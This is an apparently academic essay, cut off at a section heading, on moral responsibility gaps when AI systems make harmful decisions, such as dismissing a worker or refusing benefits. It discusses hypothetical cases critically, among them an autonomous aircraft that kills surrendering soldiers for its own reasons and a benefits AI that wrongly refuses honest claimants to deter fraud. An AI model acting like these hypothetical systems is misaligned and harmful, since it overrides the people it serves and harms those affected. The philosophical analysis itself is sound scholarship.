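In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

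The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. Sparrow also thinks that a truly autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

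The commander sent the aircraft on its mission, and armies like to treat such weapons as long-range artillery. Whoever orders the guns to fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow agrees with the comparison for the weapons that existed when he was writing. He thinks it fails for more autonomous weapons because, unlike shells, these weapons choose their targets. An officer punished for that choice would be suffering for a decision they did not control.

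That leaves the machine itself to hold responsible, but Sparrow doubts, as Véliz does, that anyone could punish something that feels nothing. For punishment to be possible, the machine's suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. An army would gain nothing by building such a machine, because it would have to care about losing it as much as about losing a soldier.

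Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. He says that respect for the enemy requires somebody to be responsible for each decision to kill, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who made it and why. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but understand too little to deserve blame for them.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers weakens his argument. He says that when armies of children kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Most people would say that whoever armed the children and sent them out is responsible, and that the children's lack of understanding makes that person's guilt worse. Sparrow could reply that such a commander is guilty of recruiting children but did not choose the particular victim. That is true, and it is a real loss to relatives who want to know why their son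 died, but the commander still bears plenty of blame.

Other critics agree that somebody must be responsible, but think that somebody can be. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would guarantee that there is somebody to punish, and it might make that person more careful. But it can't guarantee that the person deserves the punishment, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime.

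In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) questions whether somebody must be responsible for each death in war. The accepted rules of war require armies to spare civilians, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available. An army can follow all of these rules whether or not somebody is responsible for each death. Königs also suggests that an army best shows respect by killing fewer civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons.

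### Four things that can go missing

Sparrow is concerned with justice to the dead and to the officer. In 2016 John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway, considered what everybody else wants and described a "retribution gap". Königs quotes him as defining it as a mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the absence of anybody who deserves it. Danaher feared that this mismatch would damage trust in the law. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing him, add that it may tempt people to find a scapegoat.

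Danaher holds that carelessness alone doesn't deserve retribution, so on his view the gap can remain even when an engineer was plainly negligent. Königs replies that there is no reason not to punish careless people to deter others, and that this might satisfy the public too. It might not, because a fine for poor testing can seem too small a punishment when someone has died. In that case, the public lacks a wrongdoer bad enough to match its anger, but the engineer is still blameworthy.

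Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems with different causes. The examples here are about Birch, except where the problem has to involve a public body.

| What is missing | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the wrong | Nobody could have predicted or prevented a dismissal |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Ivo can't tell Maria why the system picked her |
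| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify their conduct in public | A city council uses the system, and the developer keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The developer's engineers think that fairness is the customer's problem |

Only a gap in culpability would support the laundering argument's conclusion. Even if Ivo cannot explain the choice, the director may still deserve a great deal of blame, perhaps for buying a system that nobody can explain. A failure of active responsibility may even be a reason for blame. If the firm says that every engineer assumed somebody else was testing for fairness, it has described how it went wrong, but it would need a further argument to show that this excuses it.

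All four responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes this worse by adding contributors and making the process harder to follow. They cite Virginia Eubanks's reports of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits in some American states.

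### Knowing that errors will come, but not which

The original story of Maria is too easy a test of step 4. The director agreed that absences should count whatever their cause, so anyone could have foreseen that people who had been in hospital would lose their jobs. Not knowing that Maria would be one of them doesn't excuse the director, just as not knowing who will drink from a well doesn't excuse someone who poisons it.

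Suppose instead that the director tells the developer to ignore absences that a supervisor has cleared. The system usually does so, but it sometimes misreads hospital letters, and the developer's tests show that one in twenty of the people it picks should have kept their jobs. Birch dismisses ten people a month. If the errors are independent, so that one doesn't affect the chance of another, the chance of at least one wrongful dismissal in a given month is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over a year of 120 dismissals it is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or about 99.8%, and the expected number of wrongful dismissals is six, though nobody can say in advance who will be wrongly dismissed.

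Matthias argues that knowledge of this kind doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work close to their best is no guarantee against errors. He is right that it's no guarantee, and the director can't foresee the particular error. But a director who is almost sure that a practice will make innocent people lose their jobs knows what matters for deciding whether to adopt it. The director also controls that decision. The director can't influence how the system reads Maria's letter, but can refuse to buy the system, wait for a better version, or have Ivo open the files.

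This alone doesn't make the director blameworthy, because every way of choosing whom to dismiss will produce some mistakes. Königs gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. It injures some bystanders, and she is to blame even though she could not have predicted what it would do. She might not have been to blame if she had taken proper care. If opening ten files a month would take Ivo an afternoon and catch most of the errors, Birch was careless not to have him do it. But if Birch checked every file, heard appeals, and made fewer mistakes than its managers used to, any remaining mistake might be nobody's fault.

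Philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing. A person who had no control over a harm when it happened may still be to blame because of something they chose earlier. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the storm came, but he was sober when he started drinking, and he knew he had a ship to look after. Similarly, Sparrow's artillery officer can't redirect a shell in flight but gave the order to fire.

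Tracing fails when the earlier choice was reasonable. The designers of the cancer program that Matthias describes made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse than frightening a healthy patient. A patient who gets a false alarm is harmed, but if the program was the best help available, there may be no earlier fault to trace the harm to.

Sometimes nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, though this depends a good deal on how the kind is described. "Something will go wrong" is true of every machine and too vague to guide anybody, while "Maria will lose her job in March" is more specific than any human manager could foresee. A fair description is specific enough that a careful person could have done something about the harm. The excuse also weakens as the harm recurs. If a robot that has taught itself to gallop knocks over a toddler, the manufacturer may be surprised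 the first time, but it should not be surprised by the tenth such accident.

The harm must also come from what was wrong with the earlier choice. If Birch carelessly skips its checks, but Maria loses her job because a hacker altered her records in a way no check would have caught, Birch is still careless, but its carelessness isn't why she lost her job.

Tracing is hardest when a harm results from several people's choices. Kiener gives an example in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well. One foggy day the car speeds up, the tyres slip, and it crashes. Neither choice would have caused the crash alone. If both were reasonable given what Carol and Dan could have known, tracing the crash back to them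 doesn't show that either person is to blame. This may well be the kind of harm Matthias described, for which nobody is to blame, but an unlucky combination of a driver's speed and a mechanic's repair could produce one without any AI.

### Is a blameless harm a gap?

Some philosophers would simply call the foggy crash an accident. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach the same conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or blame is appropriate and falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who could have prevented the harm. They think the real danger is a "control gap", which arises when people build machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable.

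Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can reply that the bombing in Sparrow's story differs from a landslide because the aircraft killed those soldiers for a reason, and a human pilot who acted on that reason would be a war criminal. Johannes Himmelreich includes this idea in his definition of a gap, which requires that a person who did what the machine did would have been responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on which person we imagine. A manager who dismissed Maria out of spite would be to blame, but one who misread a badly printed hospital letter despite taking every reasonable care would not. The second manager is the better comparison for a system that misread the letter.

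Königs doesn't deny that responsibility gaps exist, but he challenges anyone who believes in them to say when they occur. They need an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm but is blameless because the machine is autonomous. Carelessness and malice are poor candidates, since nobody thinks a commander who sends out a robot to kill civilians is innocent because the robot picked the victims. But if people took due care, it is hard to see what the machine's autonomy excuses them from.

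Königs then asks why a responsibility gap would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will do less to prevent harm. Königs answers that gaps arise only where people were careful, so careless people can still be blamed and the incentive to take care remains.

This is a good answer about who deserves blame, but people's incentives depend on whether others can prove them at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this difficulty in reply to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who had compared AI to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. But engineers know what reasonable precautions for a bridge are, whereas lawyers still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with a system whose behaviour many firms and users have shaped. A careless developer therefore has little to fear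 if nobody can prove the carelessness. This is a serious problem, but it is more a difficulty in proving who is to blame than an absence of anyone to blame.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), thinks Königs contradicts himself. He says a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had already addressed this in a footnote, saying that if gaps are problematic by definition, then his view is that there aren't any.

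Champagne's more substantial objection is that Königs hasn't taken autonomy seriously. Champagne argues that once a truly autonomous machine is released, its makers have no influence on what it decides. If it spontaneously murdered people, he says, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it. This is hard to believe of any trained machine, since what its makers rewarded and what they equipped it to do affect how likely it is to kill. And if a company built a machine it could not influence at all, releasing it would be reckless. Champagne himself says that people can refrain from releasing such machines.

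Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. The cases above support this. People who require control over each act will find gaps wherever a machine is unpredictable, but few gaps remain if control over the choice to use the machine can be enough.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. He means "strict" answerability, which does not require fault. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required.

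Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and of the care he was taking, even if they already know it. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason people fail to act on doesn't disappear. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. Similarly, the driver can still answer for his part in the child's death, though he can't undo it.

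By this standard, Carol and Dan are both answerable for the crash in the fog, and so are any testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed to it. Sharing responsibility doesn't leave each of them with only a small part of it, just as the two thieves who robbed the safe weren't each only half guilty. The difficulty is now practical, because a victim can't question everybody and choosing a few people would be arbitrary.

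That last claim seems too strong. Kiener accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. This gives Maria a reason to start with the director.

A larger objection is that the people at Birch may all owe Maria an explanation and still, like the lorry driver, not be to blame. Kiener replies that his critics must explain why blame would be needed if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, and he adds that blame may still be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This doesn't refute the claim that nobody is culpable, but it does mean that the claim should come after an inquiry. Maria is entitled to ask the director to show, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

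In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares people who create or use a computer system to the parents of a child who breaks a neighbour's window. The parents may not be to blame, but people expect them to apologise and put things right. Goetze thinks the system's creators and users should likewise apologise for its mistakes, fix them, and replace the system if nobody can explain its decisions.

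### Gaps that people might welcome

Danaher has since come to think that some responsibility gaps are worth having. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) starts from choices in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice isn't really tragic, handing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the consequences. Another person who takes on the choice also takes on its burden. Using an autonomous machine could reduce that burden, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

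A machine could bring considerable relief to a doctor who would otherwise have to choose between patients every night. But somebody has to decide which factors it counts, such as age or the chance of survival, and a committee that decides this has made the tragic choice in advance for every patient the rule covers. Danaher might answer that choosing a rule is easier to bear than choosing between two people in front of you. That is probably true, but a printed rule would bring much of the same relief without a machine.

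The doctor also probably doesn't need a gap in culpability. If the choice really is tragic and she makes it conscientiously, she doesn't deserve blame whichever patient she saves. Letting a machine decide would spare her guilt and other people's accusations, which matter a great deal to her but don't affect whether she deserves blame. The family of the patient who died would lose the one person who could have explained the decision to them.

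Danaher's argument applies only to tragic choices, and dismissing Maria for going to hospital wasn't one. Organisations tend to describe their ordinary bad decisions as painful ones, so anyone who accepts the argument will need a way to tell tragic choices from ordinary bad decisions.

### Gaps without any machine

Computer scientists have begun to study responsibility gaps mathematically, using a deliberately narrow idea of responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) considers several agents who act one after another, each acting once and knowing what the earlier ones did. An agent is "counterfactually responsible" for a bad outcome if the outcome happens and the agent could, on its turn, have taken an action that was guaranteed to prevent it, whatever the later agents did. There is a gap if the bad outcome happens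 and no agent is responsible in this sense, and diffusion if more than one is.

One of their examples is clemency. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and then the governor agree. If the prisoner is innocent, execution is the bad outcome.

| Board | Governor | Result | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Execution | Nobody |
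| Refuses | Agrees | Execution | Nobody |
| Agrees | Refuses | Execution | The governor |
| Agrees | Agrees | Prisoner lives | – |

When the board refuses, it can say that agreeing might not have changed the outcome, because the governor could still have refused. The governor can say that the board had already decided the matter. Both excuses are true, yet an innocent person dies and there is a gap in responsibility.

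In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov offer a way to close the responsibility gap. The board couldn't guarantee the prisoner's life, but it could have guaranteed no gap by agreeing, since the governor would then have been responsible for any execution. They call the board's responsibility for the gap second-order responsibility. If a gap remains at that level, one can ask who could have prevented that gap, and so on. They prove that with n agents, each acting once, somebody is always responsible at level n or below.

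Jiang and Naumov also study how hard it is for a computer to check a procedure for gaps when a logical formula describes the procedure. There is no gap if, *for every* way the bad outcome can happen, *there exists* an agent with an alternative action that would have prevented it *for all* later actions by the others. This alternation puts the problem in a class called Π₃, and they prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Checking for diffusion is among the hardest problems in the class Π₂, one level down, and so, to their surprise, is checking that a procedure has neither fault. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no method can do any of these checks quickly for every procedure. An organisation with a complicated chain of approvals may therefore be unable to tell whether it has left room for a gap.

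These results show that gaps of this kind can arise from how an organisation divides up a decision, even with no AI involved, and that changing the order of decisions can sometimes remove a gap. But being counterfactually responsible is very different from being blameworthy. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car. By the definition, the uncle was responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on, but the lorry driver, who could not have stopped in time, was not.

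The definition leaves out intention, carelessness and moral understanding, so it applies equally to people and machines. If a state replaced its governor with an AI, and the AI refused clemency after the board had agreed to it, the AI would be the only responsible party under it. In a footnote, Jiang and Naumov say that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now, but their mathematics includes no way to transfer it.

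Under the definition, there is no responsibility gap in the original Birch case. If the system could dismiss Maria only when the director had adopted it and Ivo had released the letter, either of them could have guaranteed that she wasn't dismissed. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible, and the definition gives no basis for saying that the director, who chose the rule, did anything worse than Ivo, who didn't open a file.

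## Should the same outcome be judged differently if a person or an AI chose it?

"Equally bad" can mean at least four things, and Maria's two dismissals are certain to match in only one of them. They can seem equally bad overall if we compare them by starting from the outcome, as Jiang and Naumov's definition does.

They match in their outcome, which is what happens to Maria. She loses her wages and her colleagues either way.

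The two cases involve different acts. At Alder, Tom decided to dismiss a woman for absences that he knew were for treatment. Nobody at Birch did that. The director agreed to a rule that counted absences regardless of cause, and Ivo released a batch of letters without reading them. Those acts may be just as impermissible as Tom's, but that would need a separate argument.

Blameworthiness depends on what a person knew, what they were trying to do and how much care they took, so knowing whether an act was permissible is not enough to tell whether the person is to blame. A manager who dismisses an honest worker because of expertly forged records has done something unjust but may not be to blame. Another manager catches a thief and is glad of the chance to dismiss her because he has always disliked her accent. He may be entitled to dismiss her, but he still deserves criticism for his motive.

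Finally, the way the firm treated Maria matters, including whether anyone listened to her or gave her an honest reason. Even a worker who deserves to lose her job has reason to complain if she first learns of it when her pass stops working at the gate.

### The case for a single standard

Maria's rent is due on the first of the month whether a person or an AI picked her. Choosing a different tool also doesn't normally lower the moral standard a person has to meet. Someone who kills a rival with a poison dispenser on a timer has broken the same rule as someone who pours the poison by hand.

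Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, turn this thought into the Partnership Principle, under which a person may use an autonomous robot for a task only if they know or reasonably believe that the robot won't violate the person's own obligations in doing it. In their example, Atticus's self-driving car runs over Betty's foot. Atticus can't plausibly excuse himself by saying that the car followed different ethical principles from his. They argue that, in practice, partners who follow different rules get in each other's way, and that it's wrong to give your dirty work to someone with fewer scruples. They allow exceptions where little is at stake. If Atticus's robot vacuum cleaner bumps into Betty's toe, he has arguably not broken his duty not to kick her.

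Read strictly, the principle is too demanding. No one can reasonably expect a system that makes thousands of decisions, or a human workforce, never to do something its owner or employer ought not to do. The principle would therefore also forbid Birch to hire managers. A more reasonable requirement is that the system respect the firm's obligations about as reliably as a careful person would.

The same standard can still lead to different verdicts. Alder and Birch both have a duty not to punish people for being ill. Tom broke it knowingly, and a director who decides that every absence counts, including those for illness, breaks it too. A director whose system misread a letter might be to blame only for the quality of the checks.

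### Deciding for no reason at all

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that it matters who or what decides even when the decisions are equally good. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, thinks their argument is unsound but states its conclusion clearly. Even if autonomous weapons could one day make moral decisions as well as people do, it would be wrong to send them to war, because they can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. The argument goes roughly like this:

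1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to regard something as a reason.
3. An AI has neither.
4. So a weapon that chooses its own targets never kills for the right reasons, even when it chooses correctly.
5. So there is a moral objection to using it.

To support step 1, they imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and enlists when his country goes to war with them. He follows every rule and shoots only enemy soldiers. They think something is still wrong with sending him to fight, and also with sending a sociopath who feels nothing about killing. They distinguish tolerating the sociopaths who end up in any army from adopting a policy of sending sociopaths to fight, and buying autonomous weapons is a policy.

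Sekatskaya would dispute step 3, because she thinks that current reasoning models already respond to reasons, though weakly. But even if step 3 is true, the argument has a problem that two of the people who proposed it have since acknowledged. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, say that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, anyone who cared about soldiers' reasons should welcome the machines.

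*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further and argues that machines that can't act for a wrong reason are preferable even to soldiers who will probably act for the right one. This argument needs a strong assumption about how bad it is to act for a wrong reason. Suppose nine soldiers in ten act for a good reason and one acts for a bad reason. If we simply add up the value of their reasons and count the machine as zero, the machine is better only if a bad reason is more than nine times as bad as a good reason is good, which might be true of killing but isn't obvious.

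At Birch, the software's lack of motives is less of an advantage than it seems. A director who wants to get rid of people with long medical absences can turn that wish into a rule, which the software will apply without malice. The decision still rests on the director's bad reason. If the director's reasons are good, the argument shows at most that nobody had a reason concerning Maria in particular.

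Purves and his co-authors also accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes. They apply it to an imaginary landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. The objection applies to this selective mine but not to an ordinary one, because only the selective mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that the selective mine would be better in another way, because it would spare civilians. Many people will find it hard to believe that the selective mine is worse in any respect, which gives them grounds to doubt that the mere absence of a reason is a moral fault.

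### Are machines bound by the rules that bind people?

Many people believe in moral constraints, rules against doing certain things to a person even when breaking them would do more good overall. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Talbot, Jenkins and Purves ask whether such rules apply to something that isn't a moral agent. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the collection containing their chapter, they conclude that an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, meaning that only results should count. This view is appealing because when a boulder rolls towards a crowd, people hope it hits as few of them as possible, and nobody thinks it has a duty not to sacrifice one person for the rest.

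Suppose a benefits office's AI refuses ten honest claimants a month and makes sure their neighbours hear about it, because it has found that this scares off enough fraudsters for the office to afford to help a hundred more people in need. An official who did this would be using the ten as scapegoats. But if constraints bind only moral agents, and the AI is not one, it has broken no constraint.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves don't infer that people are permitted to build such a machine. Its builders are moral agents, so the constraints apply to them, and a director who installed the scapegoating system couldn't defend it by pointing out that software has no duties. This makes the conclusion less radical than it sounds, but it is still rather odd, because the machine ought to sacrifice the ten claimants even though it may be wrong for anyone to build one that would do so. Hutler and colleagues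 avoid this by saying that people shouldn't give a robot a moral code they would refuse to adopt themselves. Their hospital robots would have to follow "do no harm", which forbids killing one person to save five.

The ten claimants could raise a different objection, that they had a right not to be used as a warning to others. If the wrong lies at least partly in what happens to them, not only in the character of whoever does it, replacing the official with software doesn't remove that wrong.

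### Somebody to bear the weight

None of this says much about how a decision treats the person on the receiving end. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something is missing when an AI makes a high-stakes decision about a person, even if human experts would have agreed with it. She is thinking of decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Her argument can be set out as follows:

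1. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles have duties to the particular people they make decisions about.
2. They owe those people recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's name for the respect that human beings are entitled to simply as moral agents.
3. When the stakes are high, this requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means grasping what it will do to this person's life and endorsing it as their own.
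4. An AI can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and isn't vulnerable in the way that people are.
5. So leaving the decision to an AI fails to respect the person, whether or not the decision is correct.

She thinks people who hand over decisions also lose something. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the man in front of her has a reason to keep asking whether the law is just. If software applies it, fewer people will feel the need to ask.

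Skerker and colleagues make a related argument that soldiers at war have entered a kind of bargain. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life, so a commander who sends a machine breaks the bargain. They use this to explain why so many people find killer robots grotesque, and don't expect it to convince sceptics. The argument would be hard to extend to Birch, since Maria probably never agreed to anything about who or what would judge her.

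The obvious objection to Susienka is that people often don't bear the weight of their decisions either. Sparrow had argued that autonomous weapons show disrespect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that they don't really differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. An officer who launches a long-range missile doesn't look anyone in the face, and nor does a manager who dismisses two hundred people from a spreadsheet. Susienka could agree and say that the manager has failed them too. Her argument would then place a demand on whoever is responsible for the decision, and using AI would be one of several ways to fail to meet it.

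Sparrow has also said that when a robot picks the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person lives or dies. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could come between the commander and the target in this way unless it were a full moral agent, in which case it could show the target respect itself. By the same reasoning, the software at Birch doesn't end the director's relationship with Maria. The director is still her employer and still the one treating her badly.

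Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The second claim is too strong. A patient who learns that 90% of people with her condition recover has learned something about her own prospects, and doctors often reason this way. Maria can still fairly demand that someone consider the facts that set her apart, such as the hospital letters.

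Perhaps a person could consider them after the AI has made its recommendation. Susienka criticises people who report an AI's conclusion without endorsing it as their own, which suggests that a judge who studied the case, agreed with the AI and took responsibility for the sentence might satisfy her. She doubts this would happen often, because people are reluctant to overrule the machine. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Ivo's approval doesn't count, because he didn't open Maria's file and so can't have taken her case seriously.

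Another consideration is accuracy. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that the legal scholar Aziz Huq found every possible justification for a right to a human decision inadequate. (Susienka cites him as a supporter of the right, apparently by mistake.) He would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Solove and Matsumi give a reason to be careful about what "better" means, because automated decisions tend to rely on whatever can be counted, and this can change what is being decided. Birch wanted to know who was reliable, but its system measured who had been absent. The system could be perfectly accurate about absences and still be bad at choosing whom to dismiss.

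Susienka concedes that a defendant who has faced prejudice from human judges might prefer an AI, and she wouldn't necessarily deny him one. This seems to weaken her case, because if he can choose the AI without losing dignity, respect may only require that a human decision be available to those who want it.

### A thousand benefit claims

Another invented benefits office decides 1,000 claims a year. Last year its staff refused 50 people who were entitled to the money. The director tests an AI system on the same claims, and it wrongly refuses 30. The AI and the staff make the same number of mistaken payments and cost the same.

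The director chooses a policy before anyone knows whose claims will go wrong, and isn't deciding to refuse any particular person. Alrawashdeh says the aim of hospital guidelines is to minimise the number of patients who get care too late, because even perfect guidelines will fail some of them. If every claimant runs the same risk, the AI reduces it from 5% to 3%. Each claimant then has a reason to prefer the AI in advance, including the 30 it will fail. A director who kept the old system out of pride in running a large department would have to justify that choice to the 20 extra people who went without.

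However, the totals can hide a serious problem. Suppose that both systems would wrongly refuse the same 15 people. The AI pays 35 people whom the staff would have wrongly refused, but it wrongly refuses another 15 whom the staff would have paid. If those 15 have nothing in common, the argument from lower risk still works. It may not if they all have the same rare illness, which the AI tends to misread.

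| Claimants | Wrongly refused by staff | Wrongly refused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the rare illness | 5 | 20 |
| 900 others | 45 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 |

For people with the illness, the risk rises from 5% to 20%, so they have no reason to accept the change. Telling them that it helps everyone else may not be enough. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons without relying on the total number of lives saved, because they think the ethics of war doesn't let us simply add up gains and losses across different people. Applied to the benefits office, this approach requires a justification that the 100 could accept as well as the 900. The director can easily provide one by having staff decide the 100 claims and the AI decide the rest. The office would then wrongly refuse only 15 people, so there is no good excuse for using the AI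 on everyone.

In the simpler case, where the risk is equal and the policy is justified, the office still owes something to the 30 people it wrongly refused, because they were entitled to the money. The low error rate explains why the office uses the system, but it doesn't explain why a particular woman can't pay for heating, and it doesn't cancel her claim. She should get the money, some compensation for the delay, and an account of what went wrong, even if nobody turns out to have been at fault. The 50 people the staff wrongly refused were entitled to the same.

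Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises the "optimizing mindset" he finds among computer scientists and economists, who often treat ethics as satisfying as many preferences as possible. A director who thinks that reducing 50 to 30 settles the question makes a similar mistake.

People usually get such mistakes corrected by appealing, but Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that appeals can also add errors. If mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's grades, and the grades were correct, fallible human reviewers may raise some of them and make the results less accurate overall. The article therefore recommends reviewing how the whole system performs. Suppose that 12 of the 30 claimants appeal and win, and so do 15 people whom the office was right to refuse. The number of errors rises from 30 to 33. But most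 people would think it much worse to leave 12 people without money they need than to pay 15 people who don't qualify, so the appeals may still have been worthwhile. A review of the whole system, however, could reveal the problem with the rare illness even if people who have it are too ill to appeal.

### When using an AI makes the blame worse

Handing decisions to an AI can also make people more blameworthy, and one reason is that a single mistake can affect many more claims. A caseworker who misunderstands the rules about the rare illness will mishandle her own claims, but her colleagues may get theirs right, and someone who applies again might reach one of them. If the same system decides every claim, its mistake affects everyone with the illness, and applying again doesn't help. It could therefore be negligent to give the system only as much checking as a new recruit would need.

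Knowledge also matters, because few offices know how often their staff make mistakes, while testing an AI gives an error rate. A director who has read that the system wrongly refuses 20 in every 100 people with a certain illness can't say later that nobody knew. Nor should a director be able to avoid blame by never running the test. When a test is cheap and people's livelihoods depend on it, choosing not to run it is itself a fault, possibly as bad as ignoring the result.

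Suppose the office did run some tests, but they missed the problem, and an auditor reports it in June. The director reads the report and leaves the system running until December. The refusals before June may have been an honest mistake, but the director let the later ones happen despite knowing about the problem. The software refused the same kind of people for the same reason in March and in October, and they lost the same amount of money, but the director is much more to blame for the October refusals.

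A director who ignored the same audit findings about a human department would be just as guilty. AI makes these situations more likely because one fault can affect many people and leaves records that anyone can check.

### Should blame follow results at all?

Two offices could buy this system after the same careless testing. In the first, nobody with the rare illness happens to apply that year. In the second, twenty people with the illness apply and are refused, and one of them loses her home. Most people would be much angrier with the second director, although both directors made the same choice on the same evidence.

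In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel began with the idea that people shouldn't be judged for things beyond their control, and observed that we constantly judge them for such things anyway. He adapted Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child, making the driver slightly negligent because he hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If the bad brakes contribute to the child's death, the driver will blame himself terribly. If no child runs into the road, he has been just as careless, but he has only a small lapse to reproach himself for and may never think about it.

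Judging people only on their choices doesn't remove luck from blame, because luck also affects which choices people face (a third director might have bought the same system if a salesman had called) and what sort of people they are. Nagel saw that if we discount everything that depends on luck, it may turn out that no one deserves blame for anything. He regarded this as a real paradox and didn't claim to have solved it.

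Michael Zimmerman has suggested, as a partial answer, that someone can be to blame for more things without being more to blame. The second director has twenty people to apologise to and compensate, and the first has none, but they were equally careless and deserve equally harsh criticism as people. This seems right about the directors, though it doesn't entirely explain away the feeling that the driver who killed a child has done something worse. If it is right, we should compare a person's decision with an AI's by what the people responsible knew when they chose and how careful they were, not by who got hurt.

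Luck matters less over many decisions, as with a year of dismissals at Birch. If the AI at the benefits office has a 3% chance of wrongly refusing each claim and its errors are independent, it will wrongly refuse between 20 and 40 people in about 95% of years, so the director can hardly call the result bad luck. But errors with a common cause aren't independent. If the system misreads one rare illness and hardly anyone with that illness applies, the office could go years without a complaint about a fault the system has had from the start.

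## Does following an AI excuse someone as a binding order would?

So far Ivo has argued that he didn't choose Maria. He could also argue that he had no choice about releasing her letter, because his job was to send out whatever the system produced. That defense would treat the system as a superior whose orders he had to obey. People have often defended themselves by saying they were obeying a human superior, but courts accept this only under strict conditions.

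### Sheriffs, soldiers and people under threat

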